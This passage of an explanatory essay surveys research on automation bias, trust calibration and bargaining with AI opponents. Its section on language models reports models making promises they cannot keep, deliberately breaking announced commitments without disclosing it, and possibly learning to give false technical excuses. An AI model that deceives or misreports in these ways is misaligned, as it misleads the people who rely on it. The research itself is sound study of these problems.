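### When people stop using a system

Unlike the warehouse workers, who had to stay with their robot, the camera buyer can go elsewhere. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. People who had seen the model forecast, sometimes inaccurately, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform the person. The study became the classic evidence that people give up on a machine after errors they would forgive in a human.

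The model had made no promise, though, so these participants were reacting to inaccuracy, not bad faith. Later studies suggest people can put up with errors they have learned to expect. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe research in which logistics professionals came to trust an imperfect planning system more over time because they learned to anticipate its suggestions and adjust them slightly.

In one experiment, 54 people solved six puzzles with a robot arm that failed during the second, fourth and sixth. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece. For some participants it failed in the same way each time, and for others in three different ways. Participants lost less trust in the robot, and lowered their ratings of its intelligence less, when it always failed in the same way. They also rated the robot higher when it acknowledged that something might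 have gone wrong, even if it couldn't say what.

A familiar fault is easier to plan around. A buyer can still rely on refunds that always arrive a week late, but doesn't know what to expect after a late refund, a wrong amount and a lost claim. But Tabatabaei and colleagues measured opinions of a robot that participants couldn't replace, so their results don't show that people would choose a predictable but faulty system over a competitor.

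Cooperation can also survive some broken promises. Wang and colleagues' fair GPT-4 persona occasionally broke its word, and people still cooperated with it about as often as with each other. In both cases, the machine didn't always do what it should, but people may have had a reasonable idea of what it would do.

### Taking a bad experience to the next negotiation

A customer who feels cheated may treat the next seller worse. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked 190 people in the United States to program a software agent to negotiate for them. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to let the agent use tactics such as misrepresenting their goals, hiding information and showing anger to win concessions. They then negotiated for ten minutes over 20 items with an agent that supposedly represented another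 participant, and rated the tactics again.

Some people faced a tough agent that demanded nearly everything at first and conceded slowly, while others faced one that made fair offers. Each agent was either polite or rude, and none lied.

| | Tough agent | Fair agent |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's average points | 24.7 | 30.0 |
| Willingness to deceive, before | 4.10 | 4.30 |
| Willingness to deceive, after | 4.32 | 3.99 |

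The finding that people became less willing to deceive after a fair negotiation is better supported than the one Mell and colleagues emphasise, that tough bargaining made people more willing. The increase after tough bargaining wasn't statistically significant by itself. The difference between the two changes was significant, but the tough-bargaining group had started 0.2 points less willing to deceive, so comparing changes gives a larger difference than comparing final ratings. The agents' manners, including their insults, had no reliable effect, so people seem to have responded to their offers.

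Two earlier surveys by the same researchers help explain who is likely to deceive. Among 741 people, those with more negotiating experience were slightly more willing to use deceptive tactics. People who imagined programming an agent were also more willing (average rating 4.17) than those who imagined negotiating for themselves (3.86). In the other survey, of 173 people, those whose past negotiations had been more unpleasant were more willing to deceive than equally experienced people whose negotiations had been less unpleasant.

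If a hard bargain can make someone more willing to lie, a broken promise may do so too, but the main experiment doesn't test this because none of its agents broke a promise. Any extra deception might affect people who had done the participants no harm, since participants were changing the instructions of an agent that would deal with somebody else.

### Promises that language models don't keep

Researchers programmed the robots in these experiments to break their promises, but language models make promises they can't keep even when nobody intends them to. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested models with 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder to pay the rent the next morning. A chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it can easily promise such a reminder but can't send it.

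When four small models had no tools and no information about what they could do later, 37% of their answers promised something impossible and another 9% claimed to have done it already, for a total failure rate of 46%. These figures are probably too high, because the automatic checker sometimes misread an honest refusal or a question as a promise. After a cautious correction, the overall rate is at least 31.5%.

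GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, failed in only 4.4% of its answers and usually told users that it couldn't do what they asked. It also judged the answers, including its own. Telling the small models that they couldn't act after the conversation reduced their failure rate to 25%.

Someone who misses a rent payment will probably feel that the chatbot broke its promise, even though it had no way to keep that promise. The software failed in competence. But Tang and colleagues point out that a company can check for such promises before it releases a chatbot, because the chatbot's tools determine which promises it can keep. A company that knows about the problem and does nothing has an integrity problem.

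Models also break commitments that they could keep. For *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues put nine models in one-round games where each had publicly announced a move, such as how many fish it would take from a shared lake. The models chose a different move in about 57% of scenarios. When they did, most models usually didn't mention in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. However, the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models may not have treated them as their own.

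In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had three models form a private plan, announce a move and then act, over ten rounds. When a model departed from its announcement, it had usually planned to, and in the most deceptive conditions it had planned to more than 90% of the time. But the same model could be completely honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another. So a customer who catches an AI in one deliberate lie may learn less about its general character than they would from a person's lie, and more about how it acts under those particular incentives.

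A model's apology isn't much of a guide to its next move either. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) told pairs of identical models how a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma had gone, let each apologise, and then asked for its next move. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its partner had exploited it, then kept defecting even when the partner cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after both sides had cooperated.

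In another version, a model could compensate its partner by taking on some of the partner's penalty. When GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro had defected against a cooperator and then apologised with compensation, both sides cooperated in the next round. That did not happen with Claude or Mistral, so even an apology with compensation doesn't guarantee better behaviour. No people took part in these games, but a person has one reason to prefer compensation regardless of how the model behaves later. If the shop sends the buyer $25 instead of the late $15, the buyer has the extra $10 even if they never trust the shop again.

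### False excuses

An excuse can restore trust even if it isn't true. Sebo and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people assessed a job applicant accused of filing a client's taxes wrongly. When the applicant was accused of not knowing the tax rules, people trusted them more after an apology than after a denial. When the applicant was accused of doing it on purpose, people trusted them more after a denial. Apologizing for a mistake suggests that the person will learn from it, but someone who apologizes for cheating confirms that they did it.

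Echo's game produced a similar pattern in people's opinions, but not in their immediate retaliation. After Echo celebrated, participants agreed more strongly that it had lied if it later admitted breaking its promise (an average of 6.5 out of 7) than if it falsely denied pushing the button (5.1).

*When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a study of a robot navigation task in which blaming outside factors repaired trust best and admitting a lack of integrity repaired it worst. An AI trained to say whatever keeps customers happy could therefore learn to blame every broken promise on a technical fault, even if nobody told it to lie.

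*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) notes that some people would not count a chatbot's words as an apology, because apologising requires beliefs and intentions. If apologies work best on people who think the chatbot has feelings, a company has an incentive to encourage that belief whether or not it is true.

In the refund example, a shop that kept the $15 on purpose could blame its software. A buyer who believed the excuse would put the chance of getting the next refund at 68% when it was really 54%, and would accept a deal they should refuse. Lying is risky for the shop, because Kim and colleagues found that people trusted a liar less after the truth came out than if the liar had apologised. Thousands of customers who received the same excuse might also tell each other about it. But few people will investigate a missing $15, and the shop holds the records that would show why it never arrived. A regulator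 or payment company with access to those records could check the excuse on customers' behalf.

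## Why people stop checking automated systems

People who rely on an automated system often don't notice when it fails, whereas a camera buyer can see that a refund hasn't arrived. In 1995 the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, but the crew went on relying on it, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The system was there to help the crew, and no conflict of interest was involved.

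Clifton's question about automation bias concerns research on people who supervise or consult a system that is meant to help them. People who accept the system's output instead of checking it can make two kinds of error. A driver makes an error of omission by missing a turn because the satnav didn't announce it, and an error of commission by following the satnav past a no-entry sign into a one-way street.

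### Pilots and students at the controls

Professional experience doesn't prevent these errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated routes that gave them opportunities to make errors of both kinds. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other cues and made fewer errors. Pilots also tended to remember seeing cues they had expected but that never appeared, so a pilot could sincerely report having checked.

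The pilots might have missed some of the same problems without automation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or they passed a marker on the map. This happened 100 times over eight trials of about eight minutes each.

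Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction six other times.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
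| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, or 65%. Nine of the 39 students whose results Skitka analysed followed all six, and only one followed none.

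The 3% figure probably makes the students who worked unaided look better than they were. Any response, right or wrong, counted as noticing one of the six critical events, and these students responded correctly to only 82% of the ordinary events. But the scoring was the same for both groups, so it can't explain the difference between them.

Students with the aid still made fewer errors in total, because it prevented more errors on the 88 ordinary events than it caused on the other 12.

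The students seem to have underestimated the aid's reliability. It announced 94% of events, but when asked afterwards they put the figure at 81%, and their estimate of the accuracy of its instructions was too low by about as much. The questionnaire asked about failures, which may have led them to lower their estimates. But if they believed anything like this during the task, they often followed the aid without looking at the gauge even though they expected it to fail about one time in five.

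Students' beliefs about the aid made some difference. Judging by the correlations Skitka reports, students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors, although the accompanying text describes the opposite relationship. Students who felt the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

### What made people check

A second experiment in Skitka's report tried several remedies with 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. On average they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Adding a second person had no detectable effect on either kind of error. But the second person also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from a colleague with nothing else to do.

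Displaying the word "Verify" next to every instruction didn't help either, and telling students in training that they must verify instructions worked no better than telling them that they could. Students did follow fewer wrong instructions when their training explained that people tend to rely too much on automated aids and described the two kinds of error. They still followed 2.59 on average, or 43%, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training. The explanation didn't reduce errors of omission.

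Making people accountable helped students more than it had helped pilots. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Professional pilots may already feel responsible for their aircraft, so a researcher's instruction may improve their behaviour less.

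People may follow a wrong instruction because they don't look at the other evidence, or because they look and decide that the computer is more likely to be right. To separate these explanations, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a flight computer recommended shutting down one engine and the gauge readings implied that the other was failing. The scenario stated how reliable each source was. Students generally followed the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference for the computer.

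So people can weigh a computer's advice sensibly when both pieces of evidence are in front of them. The students in the scenario didn't have to hold a joystick or remember to check a gauge, which suggests that much of the trouble in the simulator came from not looking. But Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed the errors of commission in the accountability experiment partly to ignored information and partly to a belief that the automated aid had better judgement.

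### A problem of attention

Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) brought together research on automation bias and older research on complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. They argue that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. When several tasks compete, people shift their attention from the automated one to those they have to do by hand.

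A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh shows how competing tasks affect people's monitoring of automation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. After about 20 minutes, they were much worse at spotting the system's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it varied. When monitoring the engines was their only task, they detected failures well whether the system's reliability was constant or varied.

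The finding that steady reliability can do harm has held up. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which concluded that people made significantly more errors with consistently highly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Variation probably reminds people that the system can fail. Deliberately adding variation would be a strange remedy, since the designer would have to make a good system worse.

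In this account, attention includes taking in information as well as looking at it. Parasuraman and Manzey describe experiments in which some participants followed a wrong automated diagnosis even though they had looked at all the information they needed to see that it was wrong. This makes errors of commission harder to prevent, because requiring people to open the right screen doesn't ensure that they take in what is on it.

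Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, although the explanation Skitka gave students did reduce one kind of error. In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), people who experienced failures of the automation during training later checked it more than people who had only been told it could fail, though still not always enough.

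The model in the 2010 review also includes a feedback loop. Someone who skips a check and suffers no harm has a little more reason to skip the next one. The person learns the same lesson when the system is wrong as when it is right, if the error causes no harm or the harm appears somewhere else.

### When not checking makes sense

Nobody can check everything, and automation is partly meant to make checking unnecessary. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because even a person who checks each instrument as often as they should will sometimes be looking elsewhere when one fails. Researchers need a standard for how much checking would have been right before they can call someone complacent.

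A simple one compares the cost of a check with the loss it can be expected to prevent. In this setting, let *p* be the chance that the system's output is correct. Let *L* be the loss if a wrong output goes uncorrected, *d* the chance that checking averts that loss, and *k* the cost of the check. Checking pays on average if

(1 − *p*)*dL* > *k*.

Suppose a wrong output would cost $100, checking it would prevent that loss 80% of the time, and each check takes $10 worth of effort. Someone who thinks the system is right 90% of the time expects a check to save 0.1 × 0.8 × $100 = $8, so they don't check. If the system is actually right only 70% of the time, a check would save $24 on average, so they should check. Checking is worth the effort whenever the system is right less than 87.5% of the time.

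This person reasons correctly from a mistaken belief, and better information about the system would correct it. If the system really were 90% reliable, not checking its output would be reasonable, even when the output turned out to be wrong. Someone who believes that *p* is 0.7 and has time to check but still doesn't is making a different mistake, which better information about reliability won't correct. The students in the simulator may have been closer to this second case, given how often they expected the aid to fail.

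But they may not have made a mistake. They took part for course credit, so missing a gauge had no consequences for them outside the experiment, and *L* was close to zero. Looking away from the moving target could also have worsened their tracking, which would have raised *k*. Pilots have far more to lose on a real flight, but the pilots in the study were also in a simulator.

Under the rule, holding students accountable for their accuracy raises *L*, and giving them more tasks raises *k* because each check takes attention from something else. A "Verify" label changes none of the rule's quantities, which may be why it didn't work.

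The rule also makes the harm from steady reliability look less paradoxical. Suppose an aid makes ten errors in 100 decisions, and its user checks every decision and catches 80% of the errors, so two get through. A better aid makes two errors in 100 decisions, and its user sensibly never checks, so two also get through. An experimenter who measured only the share of errors missed would find five times as much automation bias in the second user (100% against 20%), even though both users ended up with the same number of mistakes and the second did much less work.

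The rule leaves out what people learn from checking. To someone who believes *p* is 0.9, each check in the example appears to lose $2, so checking 20 outputs would seem to waste $40. But if the true figure is 0.7, those checks would reveal about five errors instead of the one or two the person expected. If the person then starts checking routinely, they save an average of $14 on every later decision. A few early checks can therefore be worthwhile even when each one loses money on its own, and they interrupt the feedback loop in Parasuraman and Manzey's model.

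### Trust that matches the system

The aim is for people's trust to match what the system can do, which Lee and See (2004) call calibration in *Trust in automation*. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* showed overtrust, while operators in some paper mills showed distrust by rejecting automated controllers that could have helped them.

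People's trust in automated systems can be right on average without telling them which systems to check. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely people's trust distinguishes between more and less capable systems. Suppose one aid is right 95% of the time and another 65%, but a worker expects each to be right 80% of the time. The worker's estimates are right on average, but with the costs in the earlier example they would check both aids when only the second needs it. Specificity is the related question of whether people trust particular functions of a system. A driver may have good reason to trust a car's lane-keeping on a motorway but not in roadworks.

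As with promises, people's trust in an automated system may not match how they use it. An operator who trusts a system may not have time to switch it on, as Lee and See point out, and one who distrusts it may be too busy to do the job by hand.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Both relying on military automation and overriding it have contributed to fatal mistakes. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 that killed three people after Patriot missile systems misidentified aircraft. The accidents happened partly because established practice was to leave the automated settings in charge. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected their combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

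Horowitz and Kahn studied how people's background in AI affects their reliance on an algorithm's advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject the advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

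A short course on AI could therefore do harm if it made people confident without teaching them much. But Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background and did not change it, so the curve doesn't show what would happen to one person who learned more. Very few participants had much technical knowledge. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, 14% of whom got both questions right. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey who had been to university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge an aircraft from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and were allowed to change their answer.

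| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely as the civilians to be misled. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, background in AI, attitudes to AI, age and sex. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust in AI was 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for civilians, so a general survey of trust would have shown almost none of the difference in how often they were misled.

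However, some of the behavior classed as automation bias in the experiment may have been a sensible response to being bad at the task. The civilians scored 52% in practice, barely better than chance with two possible answers. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking the advice of a system that might know something. Checking the wing shape again is also of little use to a person who can't read it, so the civilians' *d* in the checking rule was low.

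The last row of the table is probably misleading. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But they counted anyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice, and the totals suggest that this included people whose first answer already agreed with it. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round involved an AI, so about 524 easier rounds should have involved one. The analysis covers 516, so it can have excluded almost none of the rounds where the cadet and the AI agreed. If so, a cadet who kept a correct first answer that the AI agreed with was counted as averse to algorithms.

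The cadets did show better resolution, in Lee and See's sense. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Neither group treated AI advice very differently from a human analyst's, so the apparent bias towards automation may largely be a readiness to take advice. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser should help outside a laboratory, but it couldn't have helped the cadets in this experiment, because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random whatever they said about testing.

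Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI explain the cadets' results, but they acknowledge they can't prove it. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed. By the time the cadets took it, the public had three more years of experience with AI. The cadets had also chosen, and been selected for, a military career. An experiment that trained half of the cadets before surveying them all would be much stronger evidence.

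### Checking a language model

The aids in these experiments gave short outputs such as a warning or a label. A language model can also explain why its answer is right, which might help people catch its mistakes or make the mistakes more convincing. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) with 308 people who answered questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

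An explanation can raise a reader's *p* without making the system more accurate. A source makes checking easier and more likely to succeed, so it lowers *k* and raises *d*. This helps only if the source is real and the reader opens it. Horowitz and Kahn point out that language models have attributed nonexistent articles to real authors and journals, so a reader who treats a citation as proof may be worse off than one who had no citation.

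Training people to use AI may not protect them from its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors who were given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations without errors scored about 85%.

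Some of the gap between the two groups would exist even if every doctor had spotted every error, because the first group also lost the benefit of good advice in three cases. A third group with no AI would have shown whether wrong advice was worse than none. All the doctors had taken the course, so the experiment couldn't measure how much worse they would have done without it.

Remedies that make people do some of the work themselves look more promising than warnings or longer explanations. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about the output and verify it independently. It also found that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A hospital could apply this by having doctors record their own diagnosis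 before they see the model's. They could then compare the two, but they would still have to do the part of the job that the model was supposed to save them.

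## How far automation bias explains bargaining with AI

Automation-bias experiments studied people using machines that were meant to help them, but negotiators often face machines that aren't. Nobody stood to gain when the crew of the *Royal Majesty* believed a navigation system that was wrong. A camera shop, however, gains $15 when a customer believes its AI's claim that a $195 camera is worth $210.

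An AI can have three roles in a negotiation. An adviser suggests an offer and leaves the decision to the buyer. A delegate makes and accepts offers on the buyer's behalf. An opponent bargains for the other side. One program can have two of these roles at once. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) mentions that Walmart uses chatbots to negotiate prices and terms with its suppliers. The chatbot is Walmart's delegate and the suppliers' opponent.

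| Role | Whose interests it serves | What automation-bias research predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The user's | Users follow bad suggestions and miss problems the adviser doesn't mention |
| Delegate | The user's | Users stop checking its deals, especially after it has done well |
| Opponent | The other side's | If the habit carries over, people accept its claims and demands more readily than a person's |

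The prediction for opponents is a guess, because the machine was never an opponent in the original experiments. A faulty aid errs by accident, so its record is a fair guide to how far to trust it, but an opponent's statements are most likely to be wrong where a wrong statement helps its side. If a shop's AI answered a hundred questions about lenses correctly, that would be weak evidence that it is honest about price.

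### An AI on the other side

Fu and colleagues ran their experiment in Osaka in March 2026. Of the 78 participants, 26 played against each other and 52 played against OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each participant played ten rounds, and in each round two players divided 100 points. The first player made an offer, which the second could accept or answer with a counteroffer. If the first player refused the counteroffer, they made a final offer. If the second player refused that, both got nothing. Each new stage multiplied the value of the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

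Two selfish players can work out what to do by reasoning backward from the last stage. There, the second player gains nothing by refusing, so the first can keep all 100 points, which two delays reduce to 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. In the middle stage, the second player must therefore offer the first 60 points, which are also worth 36 after one delay (60 × 0.6). The second player keeps the other 40, which are worth 40 × 0.4 = 16 after that delay. So the first player should open by offering 16 and keeping 84, and the second should accept.

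Only one participant in the whole experiment opened with exactly 16, and only one went lower.

| | Human opponent | AI opponent | AI opponent whose points might go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits, out of 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Participants' acceptance of opening offers below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

People offered the AI less than they offered each other. They still gave it more than twice the selfish amount, although they knew that in the ordinary AI group its points were worth nothing to anyone. Some of this may have been prudence, since the AI did not accept every profitable offer. In that group, GPT-5.4 refused 20 of 130 opening offers, and each time its counteroffer would have earned it less than the offer it turned down.

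When GPT-5.4 moved first, it nearly always offered 40. If people defer to machines, they should have accepted these offers more readily than similar ones from people, but over the whole experiment the acceptance rates were almost identical. This comparison is a weak test of misplaced deference, though, because accepting 40 was the right choice for anyone who cared only about money. Even winning all 100 points in the next stage would have left a player who refused with only 100 × 0.4 = 40. Refusals therefore measure how much money people will give up to reject an unequal split.

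In the last five rounds, participants accepted unequal offers from the AI more often than from people, after allowing for the size of the offer. Fu and colleagues suggest that players came to see a person's low offer as a deliberate slight and to blame the AI less for its low offers. Participants who faced the AI also reported less anger and disappointment. Another possible explanation is that they had learned that refusing would not change the AI's offer of 40. The late difference rests on few refusals, since the two groups together refused only 33 unequal opening offers in all ten rounds.

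In the third group, each participant had a 50% chance of receiving an AI player's earnings from somebody else's game instead of their own. Points that one person let the AI keep could therefore become another person's money. People refused only 3 of the AI's 126 unequal offers, compared with 18 of 129 in the ordinary AI group, even though refusing cost them less money on average, since their own points counted only half the time.

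Fu and colleagues told participants only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, so some may have thought they would get back the points they conceded. When asked afterwards, most understood the rule, although many said it hadn't strongly affected their decisions. With 26 people in each group, a few who often refused could also account for much of the gap, but the gap remained statistically significant in an analysis that allowed for repeated decisions by the same person.

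### Bargaining against a label

GPT-5.4 may have bargained differently from a person, so the Osaka experiment can't isolate the effect of knowing that the other side is a machine. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) avoided this problem in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* by having people play every part. Their 2,234 participants bargained online in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing. Each player saw the other two labelled as human or AI but didn't know their own label. Groups stayed together for ten rounds.

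In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.73 a round, about 18% less than the £0.88 that players labelled human earned. The gap began with the first proposals. When players labelled human had one opponent of each kind, they offered 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the supposed AI.

Players labelled AI earned less than the others mainly because they got worse terms when they were included in a deal, which explained 71% of the gap. They earned less even in deals that all three players accepted. The other 29% came from being left out of deals. Players labelled AI ended up in a deal 83.5% of the time, compared with 88.2% for the others. The gap was nearly twice as large in groups with a human majority as in groups with an AI majority, and there was little sign that it shrank over the rounds.

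Some groups read that the AI acted independently, and others that it acted on behalf of a person. The gap was £0.160 a round with the independent AI and £0.148 with the delegate. A test narrowly failed to establish that this difference was small enough to ignore, so describing the AI as someone's delegate may narrow the gap slightly, but the experiment provides no good evidence that it does.

This fits the Osaka offers, which didn't rise when the AI's points might go to a person; only acceptance changed. Dvorak and colleagues also found lower offers when ChatGPT decided for someone who would keep the money. A proposer who offers an AI less keeps the difference, whereas a responder who refuses an offer destroys money that somebody might have received. Knowing that a person could benefit may therefore make people less spiteful, but have less effect on their greed.

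If people generally deferred to machines, the players labelled AI should have done better, but they did worse. However, neither experiment tests commitments directly, because the players only made and answered offers. No AI made a promise or a threat, or claimed to know what a fair price was. Someone might give a machine a smaller share and still believe what it says.

### When a machine's price seems better informed

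The evidence of deference is better when the AI names a price. *Bargaining with algorithms* (Shen and Jin, 2024) reports five studies of negotiations involving shops, businesses and private sellers. People's counteroffers stayed closer to the original offer when an algorithm had made it, because they thought the algorithm's price was precise and based on comprehensive market data. This confidence had a larger effect on people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds.

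Giving a well-informed price more weight is reasonable up to a point. Suppose two buyers think a camera is worth $190, and the shop's AI asks $210. If the first gives the AI's figure a weight of 20%, they would revise their estimate to $194. If the second gives it 80%, they would revise theirs to $206. If the AI's data support a price of $195 and the shop has told it to add $15, the first buyer's estimate is $1 too low and the second's is $11 too high. The better a buyer thinks the data are, the more of the markup they absorb. A buyer who knew about the markup could subtract it and still use the data.

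This is the closest parallel to automation bias in the bargaining research, since people treat a machine's output as a substitute for their own enquiries. Shen and Jin found that casting doubt on AI's infallibility reduced its extra influence on people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds, much as explaining automation errors to students led them to follow fewer wrong instructions. But a warning that AI makes mistakes concerns only its accuracy. A buyer could accept the warning and still overlook the $15 in the example, because it isn't a mistake.

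The studies also used negotiation scenarios, in which a poor deal may have cost participants little or nothing. Actual outcomes are more mixed. In a 2026 study by Chen and Huang, which Fu and colleagues summarise, people acting as retailers negotiated wholesale prices and quantities with language models acting as suppliers. Under most conditions, the results resembled those of earlier negotiations between people, but the models obtained higher prices when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

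Higher prices don't prove that the retailers deferred to the models. The models may have bargained better, or the retailers may have worried more about unsold stock than about the price. Free conversation also apparently helped the models less than bare offers did, though it should have helped at least as much if they had won by sounding well informed.

People can also make concessions to an AI they distrust. In *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025), business students and professional negotiators acted as suppliers to a buyer based on ChatGPT. A competitive version of the chatbot won larger discounts and better payment terms than a collaborative one, and finished sooner. Suppliers trusted the competitive version less, were less satisfied and were less keen to deal with it again. They also copied its insistent and intimidating language.

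Herold and colleagues compared two chatbots negotiating with suppliers, and the competitive one did better than the collaborative one. If suppliers had conceded because they trusted the machine, the collaborative chatbot should have had the advantage. The competitive chatbot probably demanded more, so its results may just reflect the usual benefit of a tough opening. The study included no human buyer, so it is unclear whether an equally aggressive person would have done as well.

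### Accepting an offer without deferring to it

A person may accept a bad offer from a machine because it doesn't feel like an insult. The American Marketing Association's *Bad News Send an AI Good News Send a Human* (2022) describes research on offers that are worse or better than customers expected, such as an Uber ride home at three times the price of the ride out. Customers didn't see an AI's offer as selfish or kind. They were more likely to accept a worse offer from an AI than from a person, but responded better to an unexpectedly good offer from a person.

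Deference can't easily explain both results, because someone who thought the machine's price was more accurate should also have been more willing to accept its good offers. The customer in this example may know that the price is high but have nobody to be angry with.

Yet people sometimes resent a machine's unfairness more than a person's. In *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts* (Borthakur, Diep and Plaks, 2025), people played 21 rounds of the ultimatum game. When an offer gave them the smaller share, they rejected it more often and reported stronger negative feelings if it came from an AI rather than a person. They rejected offers of the larger share less often when an AI made them.

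Other experiments found little difference between how people respond to offers from AI and from other people. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), an early version of the paper by Dvorak and colleagues, reports that the lowest offer people would accept averaged 4.17 out of 10 from ChatGPT and 4.12 from a person. When Niszczota and Antoniou asked about social norms, people considered it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a language model than the same offer from a person.

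The type of game may explain some of this disagreement. In the ultimatum game, both players know how much money there is, so an AI's offer contains no information to defer to. A price can contain information, because the seller may know more about the market. High demand might also justify the price of a ride, while a player who keeps $8 out of $10 has no similar justification. If this explanation is right, people should defer to an AI when they haggle over prices but not when they divide a known sum. The results so far roughly fit this pattern, though no single study has compared the two.

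Some people would rather not bargain with an AI. In *For What It's Worth*, Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022) ran an ultimatum game with 480 participants in which responders chose whether to play against a person, a person with an AI decision aid, or an AI acting for a person who took no part.

 

In Erlei and colleagues' experiment, most responders chose a human opponent, and they demanded more money to make a deal with the autonomous AI. Participants were also paid for accurately predicting how each opponent would behave, and responders who expected to earn the most from the AI still overwhelmingly avoided it. This is the opposite of automation bias, which leads people to rely on a machine more than its performance warrants. The preference for human opponents may fade with experience, as it did when Jiang and colleagues let people choose repeatedly between labelled bots and people.

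### When the AI works for the negotiator

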